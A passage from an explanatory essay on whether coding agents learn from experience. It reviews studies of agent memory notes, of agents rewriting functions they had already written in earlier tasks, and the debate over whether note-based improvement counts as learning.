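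General advice, mostly about how to work, helped the most, raising GPT-5 mini's average score from 52.3% to 56.0%. One memory from contest problems contained advice to write a quick test for a small fix, and an agent that followed it solved a Django task it had otherwise failed. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the ways memories helped, though another language model did the classifying. This fits the earlier research on programmers, in which a good strategy could matter more than knowing particular solutions.

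The gains on single benchmarks may be noise. The largest, 8.3 points, probably comes from solving one extra task, because the scores on that benchmark are all multiples of one twelfth. Over all six benchmarks, the agent solved about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490, which is harder to attribute to chance. Two other models also improved, by 2.6 and 1.8 points on average. The 3.7-point figure is for the best of the four forms of memory. Records of commands raised the average by only 1.1 points and lowered the score on two benchmarks, and in one case an agent followed old commands so closely that its program failed.

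### Rewriting code that already exists

Finished code is also a record of past work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents extended public Python libraries in 75 series of five tasks. Each task started a new session, but the agent's earlier code stayed in the project. From the second task on, the instructions listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to use them. The researchers checked whether the new code called the earlier functions that a reference solution used.

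Across four models and two harnesses, agents reused 83.9% of these functions in the second task but only 69.1% in the fifth. Reuse fell in all eight combinations of model and harness, by 8 to 24 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The agents opened the files and read at least part of nearly every one, so they hadn't overlooked the functions.

After the first task, 13.8% of the series contained at least one function whose logic the agent had rewritten instead of calling the existing version. By the fifth task, 50.8% did. The count is cumulative, so the increase doesn't mean that agents rewrote more as they went along. At a constant rate of 13.8% per task, about 52% of the series would have contained a rewrite by the end.

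Giving an agent more information about its earlier work didn't necessarily lead it to reuse more of that work. Qwen3.7-plus reused 30.0% of its earlier functions when the instructions didn't mention them, 67.8% when the instructions listed and described them, and 29.2% when the instructions contained their full source code. The gap between the list and the source code is far too large to be noise, but only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the gap. The agent passed between 70.2% and 72.4% of tests in all three cases, so test results alone wouldn't have revealed the duplication.

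Programmers duplicate code too, and Ma and colleagues didn't test any people on these tasks, so the study can't show that agents are worse. It does show that an agent can fail to build on its earlier work even when that work is available. A model can write a function in seconds, so writing it again may be easier than working out how to use the old one.

### Whether this counts as learning

Improvement through notes is arguably "learning", because the word usually describes a change in what someone can do as a result of experience, wherever that change is stored. Suppose a programmer could form no new long-term memories but kept notes and got better at the job each month. Most people would probably say that the programmer, at least together with the notes, had learned something. Ordinary programmers also rely on documentation and old code for much of what they know about a project.

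Zhou and colleagues take a similar view but require evidence of improvement. They count an agent as self-evolving only if experience changes some part of it, the change persists and affects later work, and that work is better than it would have been without the change, so saving a file isn't enough. By this standard, there is a fairly good case that the memory in the REM study makes the agent more efficient, but not yet that it helps the agent solve more bugs. Renor's reminders don't meet the standard for either efficiency or bugs solved.

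The main objection is that the model itself is unchanged. The improvement disappears if someone deletes the notes, and another model given the same notes may improve without having done any of the work. Kim and colleagues found small gains of this kind, although a model usually gained most from memories it had produced itself. On this view, notes are more like a manual than a skill. People also learn from manuals, but after enough practice they no longer need to look things up.

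The experiments on expertise suggest that experts see a familiar loop as a single unit, which affects how they read every program that contains one. An agent with a note about a pattern, by contrast, has to find the note, read it and decide to apply it each time. The note also takes up space in the context. The reminders and note-taking instructions added about 2,000 tokens to each of Renor's requests, so the context filled up sooner.

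Much of the disagreement is about whether "the agent" means the model alone or the whole system, including its harness and files. The system can learn from a task while the model's weights stay fixed. But a programmer typically remembers something useful from a job without deliberately recording it, whereas the agents in these studies needed someone to design what to save and when to show it.

Retraining is closer to human learning because it changes the weights, so the new model can use what it learned without looking anything up. But it is slower, and developers train on many recorded attempts at once, so the lesson from one emulator may have little effect. Any benefit goes to a later version of the model.
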